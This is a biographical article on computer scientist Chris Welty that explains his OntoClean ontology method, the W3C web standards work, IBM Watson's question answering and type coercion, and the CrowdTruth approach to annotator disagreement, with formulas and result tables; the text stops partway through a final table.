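# Chris Welty: a career from ontologies and IBM Watson to Google Research

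## Education, early research and the OntoClean method

Chris Welty is an American computer scientist known for work on ontologies, on IBM's question-answering computer Watson and on disagreement among the people who label data. He finished a doctorate at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 1995 and taught at Vassar College. During a sabbatical in Padua in 1999–2000, he and Nicola Guarino of Italy's National Research Council began developing OntoClean, a method for checking ontologies. By August 2002 he was at IBM, where he helped write OWL, the web's standard ontology language, and joined the Watson team, whose computer won on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. With Lora Aroyo he developed CrowdTruth, a method that keeps and measures the variation in people's answers. He moved to Google in 2014 and, according to his Google Research page, now works on its Gemini models, including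 human evaluation.

In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. Subsumption is the "is a" relation between classes. The class *animal* subsumes *dog* if every possible dog is an animal. An annotator, or rater, is a person who labels or judges examples used to train or test a machine. A gold standard is a set of examples whose human labels researchers treat as correct.

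### Rensselaer, Bell Labs and Vassar

At Rensselaer, Welty worked for the Free Software Foundation on versions 16 to 18 of GNU Emacs, a text editor that programmers can extend, and helped form NYSERNet, New York State's research and education network. He also moderated the *NL-KR Digest*, then the most widely read channel for announcements and discussion among researchers in natural language and knowledge representation. Knowledge representation is the part of AI concerned with writing down what a program should know so that it can draw conclusions from it.

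Welty got his start in that field during summers at AT&T Bell Labs under Ron Brachman. A 2021 speaker's biography, *Chris Welty*, places this thirty years earlier, which fits the date of LaSSIE, a Bell Labs project that shaped his dissertation. Prem Devanbu, Brachman and Peter Selfridge published LaSSIE, a knowledge base about software that people could consult, in 1991. Welty's thesis, *An Integrated Representation for Software Development and Discovery*, extended that work with a better developed ontology. For some years afterwards he also regularly helped organise the Automated Software Engineering conference, first as program chair and then as general chair.

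At Vassar, Welty stopped working on software engineering but continued his work on ontology. In 1998 he and Jessica Jenkins published a study of library subject headings, in which they argued that a hierarchy of subjects is not an ontology, although many people took it for one. The difference lies in what the links mean. A library may file books on French wine under "France" to help readers find them, but a program that read the hierarchy as a set of "is a" statements would wrongly conclude that French wine is a kind of country.

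The same mistake also occurs in hierarchies that their builders intended as ontologies, where it is harder to see. Welty took this problem to Padua. In *Supporting ontological analysis of taxonomic relationships*, Welty and Guarino (2001) complained that builders had little guidance on what makes a proper taxonomy. That paper still lists Welty's address as Vassar, but he moved to IBM soon after. In August 2002, he signed an email to the group drafting the web ontology standard from IBM's Watson Research Center (Welty, 2002). According to Ontolog Forum's *Christopher A. Welty*, he had taught for more than 14 years, at Rensselaer and Vassar, before joining IBM.

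### How OntoClean works

Experienced modellers can usually see how a taxonomy should be organised, but they have trouble justifying it to others. Guarino and Welty set out to address this problem in *An Overview of OntoClean* (2004) with a two-step procedure. The modeller first labels each class with metaproperties, which are properties of the class itself and not of its members, and then checks every subsumption link against a few constraints on which labels may stand above which. The metaproperties come from old philosophical questions, such as whether a statue and its marble are one thing or two.

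A class is **rigid** if membership is essential to all its possible members. *Human* is normally rigid, because nothing that is human could stop being human and still exist. *Student* is anti-rigid, because every student could stop being one. Membership in other classes is essential to some members and optional for others. Guarino and Welty's example is *having a brain* in the world of the Wizard of Oz, where humans must have a brain but the scarecrow doesn't need one.

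In the original papers the definition is a formula of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Writing □ for "in every possible state of affairs", a class φ is rigid if and only if

∀x (φ(x) → □φ(x))

or in words: whatever is a φ is necessarily a φ. Anti-rigidity says that nothing is necessarily a φ, ∀x ¬□φ(x). A definition in terms of time alone would not do. Someone might spend an entire life as a hospital patient, and *hospital patient* would still be anti-rigid, since that person could have been discharged.

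**Identity** concerns how to tell whether two things are the same thing. Some classes carry an identity criterion, a condition that settles this for their members. Others do not; knowing that two things are red, for example, doesn't help tell them apart. Criteria are often very hard to state, so in practice the modeller looks for essential properties instead. A statue must keep roughly its shape but the clay in it need not, which is enough to prove that they are different entities, even if nobody can state the full criterion for either.

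**Unity** concerns what belongs to a thing and what makes it a whole. The class *ocean* carries unity because every ocean is a whole with a boundary; at least some water, for example, is clearly outside the Atlantic. An amount of water has no such boundary and remains the same amount even if it scatters or mixes with other water, so *amount of water* carries anti-unity. The class *legal agent* falls between the two because people and companies are both wholes, but for different reasons.

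**Dependence** holds when a member of one class can exist only if a member of some other class exists. Food is the usual example, since there is no food without something to eat it. Guarino and Welty found dependence difficult to formalise and relied on intuition for it in their overview.

The constraints follow from the fact that a subclass inherits whatever is true of all members of the class above it. For any subsumption link:

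1. If the upper class is anti-rigid, the lower class must be too.
2. If the upper class carries an identity criterion, the lower must carry that same criterion.
3. The same goes for a unity criterion.
4. Below a class with anti-unity there can only be classes with anti-unity.

In a second edition of the chapter Guarino and Welty (2009) added a fifth, by which a subclass inherits dependence as well.

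### Three corrections to a taxonomy

To demonstrate the method, Guarino and Welty assembled a taxonomy of 22 classes. They took most of its links from existing ontologies, including WordNet and the 1993 version of CYC, a large project to encode common sense. Each link sounds reasonable when read aloud.

One of them placed *animal* under *agent*. By an agent Guarino and Welty mean anything that plays a causal part in an event, which may be a person, a bomb or the wind. Nothing has to be an agent, so the class is anti-rigid. *Animal* is rigid, and the first constraint forbids the link. What the modeller had in mind was that animals *can* be agents, which is a statement about who may fill a role. Object-oriented programmers often express this as a subclass, and the habit carries over. The proposed repair is to delete the link and to state separately that every agent is either an animal or a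 social entity. (That statement sits badly with the bomb and the wind, which are neither.)

The time example came from an actual modelling project, in which somebody wanted *time duration* to subsume *time interval*, making every interval a kind of duration. One o'clock to two next Tuesday and two o'clock to three next Wednesday are different intervals because they occur at different times. If they were durations, they would have to be the same thing, because there is only one duration of one hour. "All intervals are durations" is a loose way of saying that all intervals *have* durations, and the ontology needs a different relation for that.

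Making *living being* a subclass of *amount of matter* breaks two constraints. An amount of matter, such as a kilogram of clay, can be scattered and remain the same amount, so its class has anti-unity, while a living being has to form a connected whole. The two classes also have conflicting identity criteria, because removing some clay from a lump leaves a different amount of clay, but a person is still the same person after cutting their fingernails. Guarino and Welty replace the subclass link with a relation of constitution, in which matter constitutes the living being without being identical to it. They call confusing these two relations one of the most common mistakes they have met. The same confusion occurs with clubs, since a bridge club and a poker club may have the same members and still be two clubs.

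Guarino and Welty's treatment of *animal* and *physical object* is more contentious. Classifying animals as physical objects violates no constraint, but they reject it because they have decided that being alive is essential to an animal. On that view, an animal ceases to exist at death while its body remains, so the two are separate entities and an animal is not a physical object. Many readers will resist that conclusion, and they are free to, because it depends on treating life as essential. Guarino and Welty admit that a modeller could instead treat being alive as a passing condition, which would remove the basis for their argument.

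### Repairs to the logic

Philosophers and logicians began analyzing the formulas almost immediately. In *Towards a Consistent Logical Framework for Ontological Analysis* (2001), A. Kaplan found the insights useful but the formal statements flawed, with inconsistent notation, some claimed consequences that did not follow, and definitions that made certain metaproperties trivial.

Suppose that *student* subsumed *human*, which the first constraint forbids. Because *human* is rigid, any human is human in every possible state of affairs. If every human is a student, that individual is also a student in every possible state of affairs, which contradicts the anti-rigidity of *student*. The argument requires that at least one human be possible and that "every human is a student" hold in all possible states of affairs. Guarino and Welty had first defined subsumption without that necessity, and if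 all humans merely happened to be enrolled this year, there would be no contradiction.

The rigidity formula had a gap of its own. It puts a condition only on things that are in fact members of the class, so a class with no members meets it automatically. *Mars colonist* is plainly a role, and yet it would count as rigid for as long as nobody lives on Mars. Kaplan's version closes the gap by starting from possible membership, with ◇ for "in some possible state of affairs":

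∀x (◇φ(x) → □φ(x))

This requirement in turn proved too strong for some purposes. If *person* is rigid, it implies that Aristotle is a person even in a world where his parents never met and he never existed. In 2004, William Andersen and Chris Menzel argued that the requirement should apply only at times and in worlds where the individual exists, and a group led by Massimiliano Carrara proposed a similar restriction that year.

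In *Towards OntoClean 2.0*, Welty and Andersen (2005) argued that all the definitions were correct but described different kinds of rigidity, which they arranged in a framework of sixteen metaproperties. Their reason was practical. Many ontologies list Aristotle as a person and also make *person* a subclass of *living being*, even though he is dead. In a library catalogue, dead authors must still count as persons, while in other systems people should exist only while they live. Both uses are valid, but anyone merging two databases that differ on this point should know that they use "person" in different senses. Welty and Andersen also answered the common complaint that OntoClean requires modal logic. The formulas define the labels, but users can apply the constraints without reasoning in modal logic.

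### Does it help, and can people do it?

*Evaluating Ontology Cleaning* (Welty, Mahindru and Chu-Carroll, 2004) tested whether a cleaner ontology makes a program work better. It acknowledged that the discipline had made many claims for its usefulness and tested very few. The team used OntoClean to improve the ontology of a search system that relied heavily on it, then compared the system's performance using precision (the share of returned results that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant results that the system returns). Cleaning improved performance. Knowledge of the subject area also improved the search more than techniques that use none, such as ranking pages by the links between them. This is good evidence because it measures the effect on a task rather than the elegance of the taxonomy, but it comes from one system, and an inventor of the method was on the team. It also leaves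 open how well anyone else would manage the labelling.

OntoClean's constraints can be checked mechanically once the concepts are labelled, but people have to supply the labels and may disagree about them. Völker, Vrandečić and Sure ran into this problem while building a tool to label concepts automatically, described in *Automatic Evaluation of Ontologies (AEON)* (2005). They needed a gold standard to train and test the tool, but could find only 30 to 40 labelled concepts in the published literature. They therefore asked experts to label Proton, a general-purpose ontology of 266 concepts, by hand. Most of the experts replied that this would take more than a week, and some thought a month. Two eventually agreed to do it, one of the three researchers joined them, and they worked within a limit of four to six hours.

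The percentages below are the share of concepts that the experts labelled the same way, treating a plain negative and an "anti" label as equivalent. Only two experts labelled unity.

| Metaproperty | Experts 1 and 2 | Experts 1 and 3 | Experts 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigidity | 58.7% | 63.0% | 71.1% | 46.3% |
| Identity | 66.4% | 71.7% | 71.1% | 54.5% |
| Unity | 61.1% | – | – | – |
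| Dependence | 48.9% | 75.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

These figures overstate how well the experts agreed. Experts 2 and 3 agreed on rigidity for 71 percent of concepts, but each had called most concepts rigid, and random labelling in the same proportions would produce about 68 percent agreement. The other two pairs' agreement on rigidity was roughly five and ten percentage points above chance. The dependence row deserves little weight, because the third expert labelled only 64 concepts for it and marked all but one as dependent.

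Völker and colleagues found that the experts were consistent on concepts resembling those in Guarino and Welty's published example and close to random on the rest. They concluded that the experts had probably reasoned by analogy with the example instead of applying the definitions. Haste may explain part of the result, since others had wanted a week or more. The documentation was also open to interpretation, and some questions have no neutral answer, such as whether *Dalai Lama* is rigid. An outsider sees it as an office to which a person is chosen, but in Buddhist belief, as the study describes it, a person is the Dalai Lama from birth or not at all. Labelling the concept either way commits the ontology to a view its builders may not have intended.

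Their tool, AEON, counts phrases on the web instead of relying on individual judgement. If many pages contain "is no longer a student", that is evidence against the rigidity of *student*. On rigidity, AEON averaged 54 on a 100-point measure that combines precision and recall, a modest gain over the 47 for random labelling. It did better on the concepts that experts agreed on. The approach has trouble with ambiguous words such as "glass", which can mean a drinking glass, which is a whole, or the material in a window.

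Guarino and Welty had anticipated the criticism that OntoClean is subjective. In 2004 they wrote that the method is meant to let people explore the logical consequences of a decision about what a class is like, not to help them make that decision. In the 2009 edition they said more firmly that the choice depends on how the modeller conceives the domain and that no method can force it in advance. In *AEON*, Völker, Vrandečić and colleagues (2008) accepted that OntoClean came with no promise of uniform choices, but reported that the extent of the disagreement still surprised them.

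The defence is persuasive when people mean different things, because two modellers who label *Dalai Lama* differently learn what they disagree about. It is less persuasive for Proton, where the experts worked from the same list, with short descriptions of most of the concepts. Agreement so near to chance looks more like guessing than considered disagreement, and constraints applied to guesses will flag links more or less at random. OntoClean therefore seems safest when used by people who already know what they mean and have to defend it. Alan Rector, a veteran of medical ontologies, told Guarino and Welty that the method had cut the time he spent arguing with doctors over whether his way of modelling the world was right.

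## Web ontology standards and IBM's Watson

By December 2004, Welty's email signature listed the Knowledge Structures Group at IBM's Watson Research Center. Much of his early work at IBM went into standards for the Semantic Web, a plan for publishing data on the web in a form that programs can combine and reason about. Its originators mainly wanted to connect the databases behind most web pages, which required shared languages for stating what the data meant.

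### Standards for data and rules

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, lets an author define classes and relations precisely enough for a program called a reasoner to work out what follows from them, or to detect when two statements contradict each other. Welty, Michael Smith and Deborah McGuinness edited the *OWL Guide*, which introduces the language using an ontology of wine as its example.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which issues the web's standards, then set up a task force to advise on building ontologies. Welty and McGuinness coordinated it, and W3C's *Ontology Engineering and Patterns Task Force (OEP)* lists the notes that its members had finished or planned by April 2006. One of these, *Defining N-ary Relations on the Semantic Web* (Noy and Rector, 2006), to which Welty contributed, deals with the basic limitation that an OWL property can link only two things. A purchase, for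 example, involves a buyer, a seller, an object and a price. The note proposes treating the purchase itself as a member of a class. It specifies that every purchase has exactly one buyer (a person), exactly one seller (a company) and at least one object. If John buys a book called *Lenny the Lion* for $15 as a birthday present, the ontology records one purchase, with separate links to John, the bookshop, the book, the price and the reason.

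Welty also edited a draft on parts and wholes with Alan Rector. OWL has subsumption built in but no "part of" relation, so builders have to define their own, which is harder than it looks. For example, a tyre that is part of a car today may later be replaced. Welty was drafting another note on relations that hold only for a time, using the example of "Chris", who is a member of W3C from September 2004 to September 2005. He also planned a note on what the subject of a book is, which he had written about in 1998, and one on why Semantic Web developers had come to use "semantics" and "ontology" as near synonyms.

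The Rule Interchange Format was intended as a standard way to exchange rules between software products. Many companies already ran software on rules such as "if a customer has spent over $1,000 this year, apply a discount", but each product stored its rules in its own way. W3C set up a working group to produce the standard in November 2005, as it announced in *World Wide Web Consortium Launches Rule Interchange Format Working Group* (2005). On 1 December, Hawke (2005) told the group that Welty would chair it with Christian de Sainte Marie of the software company ILOG.

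A workshop earlier that year had made it clear that the single rule language many people had hoped for on the Semantic Web would not suit everybody. The group instead designed what *RIF Use Cases and Requirements* (Paschke, Hirtle and colleagues, 2008) describes as a family of dialects for translating rules from one system to another. One dialect covers logical rules, which state what follows from what. Another covers production rules, which tell a program what to do when a condition holds. The two share a common core. Accounts of Welty's career usually date his time as chair to 2005–2009, but W3C's *RIF Working Group* page still listed him in autumn 2010, a few months after the main standards came out on 22 June.

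### Cleaning up facts extracted from text

All of this assumed that somebody had already put the knowledge into a formal language. Dolby, Fan and colleagues pointed out in *Scalable Cleanup of Information Extraction Data Using Ontologies* (2007) that most of what organisations know is in ordinary prose. IBM had software that could extract facts from prose in bulk, but it made many mistakes. In 2006 Welty and J. William Murdock described SemantiClean, a system that used an ontology to catch some of them.

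One sentence mentioned the withdrawal of "tactical nuclear bombs" from US Navy ships. The extraction software labelled both "nuclear" and "bombs" as weapons and recorded that "nuclear" owned "bombs". Under the ontology, only a person, an organisation or a geopolitical entity such as a country can own anything, none of which can be a weapon. The claim contradicted the ontology, so SemantiClean discarded it.

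The system added facts one at a time and dropped any that made the collection inconsistent. This improved the precision of the extracted relations by 8 and 15 percent in two experiments. The method can catch only facts that the ontology rules out, so it would miss a false report that one company owned another.

SemantiClean was also slow. The extraction software could process about a million documents a day on a desktop computer, but SemantiClean could process only hundreds. When several facts conflicted, it also dropped whichever came last, even if an earlier one was the mistake.

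Dolby and eight colleagues, including Welty and Murdock, addressed the speed problem by checking a summary of the data. Their program merges individuals that belong to the same classes into a single representative, which takes on all their relations. If this much smaller summary is consistent, the full data must be too. Merging can create contradictions that the full data does not contain, so when the program finds one, it splits the representatives involved and checks again until the contradiction either disappears or proves real. If the contradiction is real, the program deletes one of the facts responsible.

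The program took 67 minutes to process 3,683 documents containing about 514,000 extracted relations, and it removed 9,574 facts. Dolby and colleagues calculated that at most 967 of those deletions were unnecessary. The true number was probably much lower, since the same calculation gave a maximum of 89 for a smaller set in which they found only 7 unnecessary deletions. The program still chose at random which of the conflicting facts to delete.

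In both systems, a single conflict with the ontology could remove a fact for good. The Watson team began with a similar approach to judging answers but gave it up.

### How Watson answered a clue

On *Jeopardy!*, three contestants compete to name the person or thing a clue describes. The first to press the buzzer after the host finishes reading the clue gets to answer, and a wrong answer costs the value of the clue, so contestants need to know how likely they are to be right. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) analysed nearly 2,000 past games and found that winners typically got to answer 40 to 50 percent of the clues and were right on 85 to 95 percent of those. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, got to answer 62 percent of the clues on average and was right on 92 percent of those.

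After four weeks of adaptation, IBM's existing question-answering system got 13 percent of a sample of clues right. The team also tried two simpler approaches, plain text search and database lookup. Text search found more of the answers but gave little indication of which ones to trust. Database lookup gave a better indication, but only for the few clues that the program could match to its data. By the end of 2007 the team had adopted a new architecture, DeepQA, which combines many methods so that no single one determines the answer.

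DeepQA starts by analysing the clue. One clue asked for a "maneuver", invented in the 1500s to speed up a game, that involves two pieces of the same colour. The answer is castling, in chess. The software parses the sentence and picks out "maneuver" as the lexical answer type, the team's term for the word that gives the kind of answer wanted. It also breaks complicated clues into parts. When a clue asked for the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, it first had to find the four countries.

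Next, Watson generated candidate answers by searching a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, databases and other sources. It had no access to the internet during play. Looking up the answer in a database worked for fewer than 2 percent of clues. The search was deliberately broad because Watson could not recover an answer it missed at this stage. It produced several hundred candidates, and for about 85 percent of clues the right answer was in the top 250. A quick round of scoring then cut the list to about 100.

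For each remaining candidate, Watson searched for more evidence and passed it to over 50 scoring programs. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974. One retrieved sentence was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Programs that compare words give Ford and Nixon almost the same score, since both names are in the sentence. A program that compares grammatical structure gives Nixon a higher score because he received the pardon. Other programs check dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, they rule out Thoreau, born in 1817, and leave Cervantes.

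The last step merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and turns all the scores into one confidence. In simplified form, with scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₀ to wₙ:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

The result always lies between 0 and 1. The system learned its weights from about 3,000 questions with known answers and used different weights for different kinds of question. Watson then pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough for the state of the game.

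Watson took two hours per clue on a single processor. IBM Research (2010) reported that this fell to about two seconds after the team spread the work over roughly 3,000 processor cores.

### Type coercion

The part of Watson closest to Welty's earlier work was deciding whether a candidate answer was the right kind of thing. The team started with a common method in which they fixed a list of answer types in advance, marked everything in the text that belonged to one of them, and considered only candidates of the type the question asked for. Welty, Murdock and colleagues (2012) explain why this could not win at *Jeopardy!* in *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing in Watson*.

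IBM's list had over 100 types, which was large for the time but covered fewer than half the questions. The clue writers used about 5,000 different type words in a sample of 20,000 questions, and roughly one new question in eight introduced another. The writers made up some of these words, such as "scarefest" for a horror film. Even for types on the list, the software recognised the type in the question about 70 percent of the time and marked the right answer in the text about as often. Both steps had to succeed, so the method could work at most about 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) on less than half the questions.

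With type coercion, Watson first found candidates without requiring any particular type, and only then scored how well each one fitted the type word in the clue. If the clue asks for an actor and the candidate is Tom Hanks, a type coercion program has to find Hanks's entry in some source, find what corresponds to "actor" in that source, retrieve the types given for Hanks and compare them with it. Each step can go wrong, so the team measured the error rate of each and allowed for it in the score. Scores run from −1, for strong evidence against the type, to 1, with 0 meaning that the source offers no evidence either way.

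Watson had 14 such programs. One used the first sentences of Wikipedia articles, which usually state what their subject is. Another checked whether the type word was part of the candidate's name, so that Watson could recognize King Ludwig as a king even if he was missing from a list of kings. A third used Yago, a large taxonomy built partly by machine, to which the team added about 200 statements such as "no person is a country". This program checked for subsumption and for the kind of contradiction SemantiClean had looked for, but here a contradiction only lowered a candidate's score. The team did not merge the different sources' type systems into one ontology.

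To test the approach, Welty and colleagues ran 3,500 unseen *Jeopardy!* questions through the version of Watson that played on television and a "lite" version that scored candidates on little besides the search results. They used the program based on the old list of types in two ways, as a filter that removed candidates of the wrong type and as one more source of evidence. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The "top 70%" columns give the share correct among the 70 percent of questions on which the system was most confident.

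| How the system used types | Lite: accuracy | Lite: top 70% | Full: accuracy | Full: top 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50.0% | 63.4% | 65.5% | 81.4% |
| Old list, as a filter | 45.9% | 62.1% | 55.3% | 74.9% |
| Old list, as evidence | 53.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 84.2% |
| All type coercion programs | 58.5% | 75.0% | 70.4% | 87.4% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same information about types. In the full system, using this information as evidence raised accuracy by 2.4 points over ignoring types, while using it as a filter lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. A filter permanently removes any correct answer it wrongly rejects, whereas dozens of other scores can still outweigh a mistaken low score for type.

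That also explains why the filter did more damage in the full system than in the lite one, which used little other evidence. Until Watson reached about 50 percent accuracy, the team could not show any advantage for the new approach, and Welty and colleagues accept that filtering is reasonable for weaker systems. However, they only simulated the old method, by filtering Watson's candidates, because its search engine could not search by type. The experiment also tested only one list of types, and a more accurate filter would presumably have done less damage.

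### The match against Jennings and Rutter

Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, another of the show's most successful contestants, over two games. The match was recorded at IBM's laboratory on 14 January 2011 and aired on 14–16 February. It followed what project leader Ferrucci (2013) describes as almost four years of intensive work.

Watson's most famous mistake came in the final round of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered Toronto.

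The clue referred to the city only as "its", so it contained no type word for the type coercion programs to use. The category did name the type, but *Jeopardy!* categories are often puns or loose hints, and Watson treated them as weak evidence. Ferrucci added that there are American cities called Toronto and that the Canadian one has an American League baseball team. Welty suggested that the second half of the clue was another cause, because it was not a complete clause. Watson may not have parsed "second largest" as the second largest airport, in which case it lost the evidence from Midway.

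A strict filter for American cities would have removed the Canadian Toronto, but the experiment showed that such a filter would also have lost many answers elsewhere. Watson's confidence was 14 percent for Toronto and 11 percent for Chicago, its second choice. That would have been too low for it to buzz on an ordinary clue, but every contestant has to answer in the final round. Watson had bet only $947.

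| | First game | Match total |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | $35,734 | $77,147 |
| Ken Jennings | $4,800 | $24,000 |
| Brad Rutter | $10,400 | $21,600 |

Jennings attributed much of the margin to the buzzer. The human players waited for a light before pressing and needed tenths of a second to react. Watson received an electronic signal and could press within about eight milliseconds. IBM had given Watson a mechanical finger to press a real button, as the show's staff requested, but it was still faster than its opponents.

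Watson's creators denied that it had an advantage in speed, because people can listen to the host and anticipate the light, whereas Watson always waited for it and could press only once it was confident in an answer. They were right about this, but few people can time a guess to within a few hundredths of a second, and a player who presses too early is locked out for half a second. In a practice round the day before the match, none of the three players gave a wrong answer and Watson still won, with $4,400 to Jennings's $3,400 and Rutter's $1,200, so the buzzer must have mattered a great deal between players that good.

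Watson got 70 percent right on the 3,500-question test, where it had no opponents to race, so that test is better evidence of its ability than the match. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned in 2010 that a few games are too small a sample to measure how well a system answers questions. Watson was then winning 64 percent of its practice games against former contestants. They had also tried DeepQA on a standard set of research questions unrelated to the show, where it reached 67 percent accuracy after some adaptation.

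Ferrucci led a core team of about 20 researchers, with partners at several universities. Welty was one of the team's technical leaders and one of 12 authors on *Building Watson*, which lists Ferrucci first and the rest alphabetically. He also collaborated on type coercion, as the first of four authors on the comparison with filters and the last of the same four on an earlier paper, *Leveraging Community-Built Knowledge for Type Coercion in Question Answering* (2011).

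Welty explained the science on the television broadcasts and hosted a viewing party at Rensselaer on all three nights. He also shared the Feigenbaum Prize, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence awards for experimental research. That June he gave a talk on Watson at VU University in Amsterdam. IBM next planned to adapt the system to medicine, and this plan soon led him to study how people label data.

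## Work with Lora Aroyo in Amsterdam on disagreement among annotators

Watson had learned from quiz questions with known answers. To adapt it to medicine, IBM wanted software that could read a medical sentence and recognise, for example, that a drug treats a disease. Training this software required sentences that people had already labelled, which usually meant hiring medical experts and giving them strict guidelines. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, describe that method as slow, expensive and hard to transfer from one subject to another.

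Welty looked for an alternative with Lora Aroyo, a computer scientist at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. They turned to crowdsourcing, in which many people with no special training do small tasks online for a few cents each. IBM gave Aroyo Faculty Awards for this work in 2012 and 2013. Aroyo gave a talk on it in October 2012, according to VU Amsterdam, and she and Welty published a paper that year on making use of disagreement among people who label events.

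The collaboration continued after Welty left IBM in the summer of 2014. By 2017 he held VU's endowed chair in Cognitive Computing alongside his job at Google, and he gave his inaugural lecture on 15 May 2017. According to Amsterdam Data Science's *Chris Welty Inaugural Speech*, he presented Watson as a sign of a coming age in which machines understand people in their own language. He also asked why progress had become so fast after 60 comparatively slow years, and gave more data and computing power as part of the answer. That year he gave a keynote under the same title at the SEMANTiCS conference. According to the conference's fuller summary, he said AI had also given up the idea of machines as perfect rational thinkers. Welty argued that because cognition depends on perception, which is imperfect, knowledge and reasoning are inherently subjective and ambiguous.

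### Seven myths about labelling

Two years earlier, Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, had made that argument about the data used to train machines. They listed seven beliefs that they considered myths:

1. Every example has one correct interpretation.
2. Disagreement among annotators is bad and should be reduced.
3. Detailed guidelines improve the labels.
4. One annotator per example is enough.
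5. Experts label better than other people.
6. All examples deserve equal weight.
7. Labels stay valid once somebody has collected them.

Their main example is a sentence reporting that gadolinium agents, used in patients with severe kidney failure, "show signs of" a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Annotators had to choose the relation it expresses between the drug and the disease from those in UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. Some chose "cause" and others "side effect". By definition, a cause is strictly sufficient to produce its effect, while a side effect is a condition that may arise from a drug. But neither experts nor lay people could tell which one a sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty concluded that the distinction may be one that belongs in an ontology but that people don't ordinarily make in writing.

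The work with Aroyo took a new position for Welty, a co-inventor of OntoClean. When modellers labelled the same classes differently, Guarino and Welty had replied that each modeller must decide what a class means, but an annotator cannot decide what somebody else's sentence means.

Stricter guidelines can force annotators to agree, but Aroyo and Welty thought this only "perfumed" the agreement scores. The 2002 guidelines for ACE, a project on extracting facts from text, took more than a year to write. They required annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under them, a statement that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as locating her in the capital, although on one clear reading she had left.

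Two sentences about typhus show how disagreement can be useful. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, every annotator chose "treats". Another sentence said that with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT during the Second World War to control the insects that carry typhus. Annotators gave mixed answers for this one, including both "treats" and "prevents". A thoughtful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence never states it, so it is a poor example for teaching a program how people write about treatment. Labeling both sentences "treats" would have hidden this difference.

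### How CrowdTruth scores an answer

For the medical task, annotators chose from twelve relations plus "none" and "other", and could pick more than one. CrowdTruth records each person's choices on a sentence as a list of fourteen ones and zeros and adds the lists together. If v₁ to v₁₄ are the resulting vote counts, the score of relation r is

score(r) = vᵣ / √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v₁₄²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the sentence's vector of votes and a vector with a vote for r alone. The cosine equals 1 if every vote went to r and 0 if none did. Sentence 225527745 in the article received 15 votes across five relations. The length of its vector is √(25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1) = √55, or about 7.42.

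| Relation | Votes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 5 | 0.67 |
| Side effect | 4 | 0.54 |
| Manifestation | 3 | 0.40 |
| Symptom | 2 | 0.27 |
| Associated with | 1 | 0.13 |

The highest score, here 0.67, also measures how clear the sentence is. On a nearby sentence, all 13 votes went to "symptom", so its clarity is 1. A system that kept only the most popular answer would record "cause" for the first sentence and "symptom" for the second, and treat the two labels as equally certain.

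Aroyo and Welty view the score as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation. That is hard to take literally, because "cause" scores 0.67 with only a third of the votes, so the score works better as an index of an answer's support relative to its rivals. They weight sentences by clarity, so a program learns less from unclear ones and is penalized less for getting them wrong. Watson had handled doubtful evidence similarly in its type scores.

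Vote counts can also show where a disagreement comes from. If people disagree about one sentence and agree on the rest, the sentence is probably unclear. If annotators who choose one relation often choose a particular other one too, the two relations are hard to tell apart. If one annotator disagrees with everyone else on many sentences, that annotator may be the cause.

### Crowds, experts and majority votes

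In most data sets, the great majority of examples, often more than 90 percent, have a label from only one person. To find out how many people should label each sentence, Aroyo and Welty gave the same 30 sentences to 10, 20 and 30 workers. The distribution of answers was the same with 20 workers as with 30, but different with 10. In further tests, the lowest number of workers that gave stable results was 15, though Aroyo and Welty expected this to vary by subject.

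They also compared the crowd with medical experts, who agreed with each other on only 30 percent of the sentences. Where the experts agreed, the crowd's most popular answer matched theirs 95 percent of the time. The crowd's answers as a whole included 91 percent of the experts' annotations. This is less impressive, because 30 people who may each choose several relations will together choose many of the possible ones.

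Averaged over the twelve relations, accuracy was .81 for the crowd and .79 for the experts. Aroyo and Welty took this as evidence against the fifth myth, but the crowd's lead comes entirely from "associated with", where it scored .87 and the experts .31. Without that relation, the averages are about .80 for the crowd and .84 for the experts, who did better on seven of the twelve. The experts also scored much higher in two further rows, headed "rank" (.98 to .73) and "top" (1.00 to .74), but the article doesn't explain either heading. Aroyo and Welty also don't explain who decided which answers were accurate, which is odd in an argument against single correct answers. The figures support using a cheap crowd in place of experts for many relations, but they don't show that experts are no better.

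Dumitrache, Aroyo, Welty and colleagues later compared CrowdTruth with majority voting on four tasks, in a broader test published in the journal *Semantic Web* in 2021. An answer won the majority vote if at least half the workers chose it. If none reached half, the most popular answer won. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Task | Items | Workers per item | CrowdTruth | Majority vote | Experts |
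|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in medical sentences | 975 | 15 | .908 | .847 | .895 |
| Events in tweets | 3,019 | 7 | .955 | .932 | – |
| Event words in news sentences | 200 | 15 | .956 | .544 | .963 |
| Keywords for sounds | 284 | 10 | .843 | .258 | .450 |

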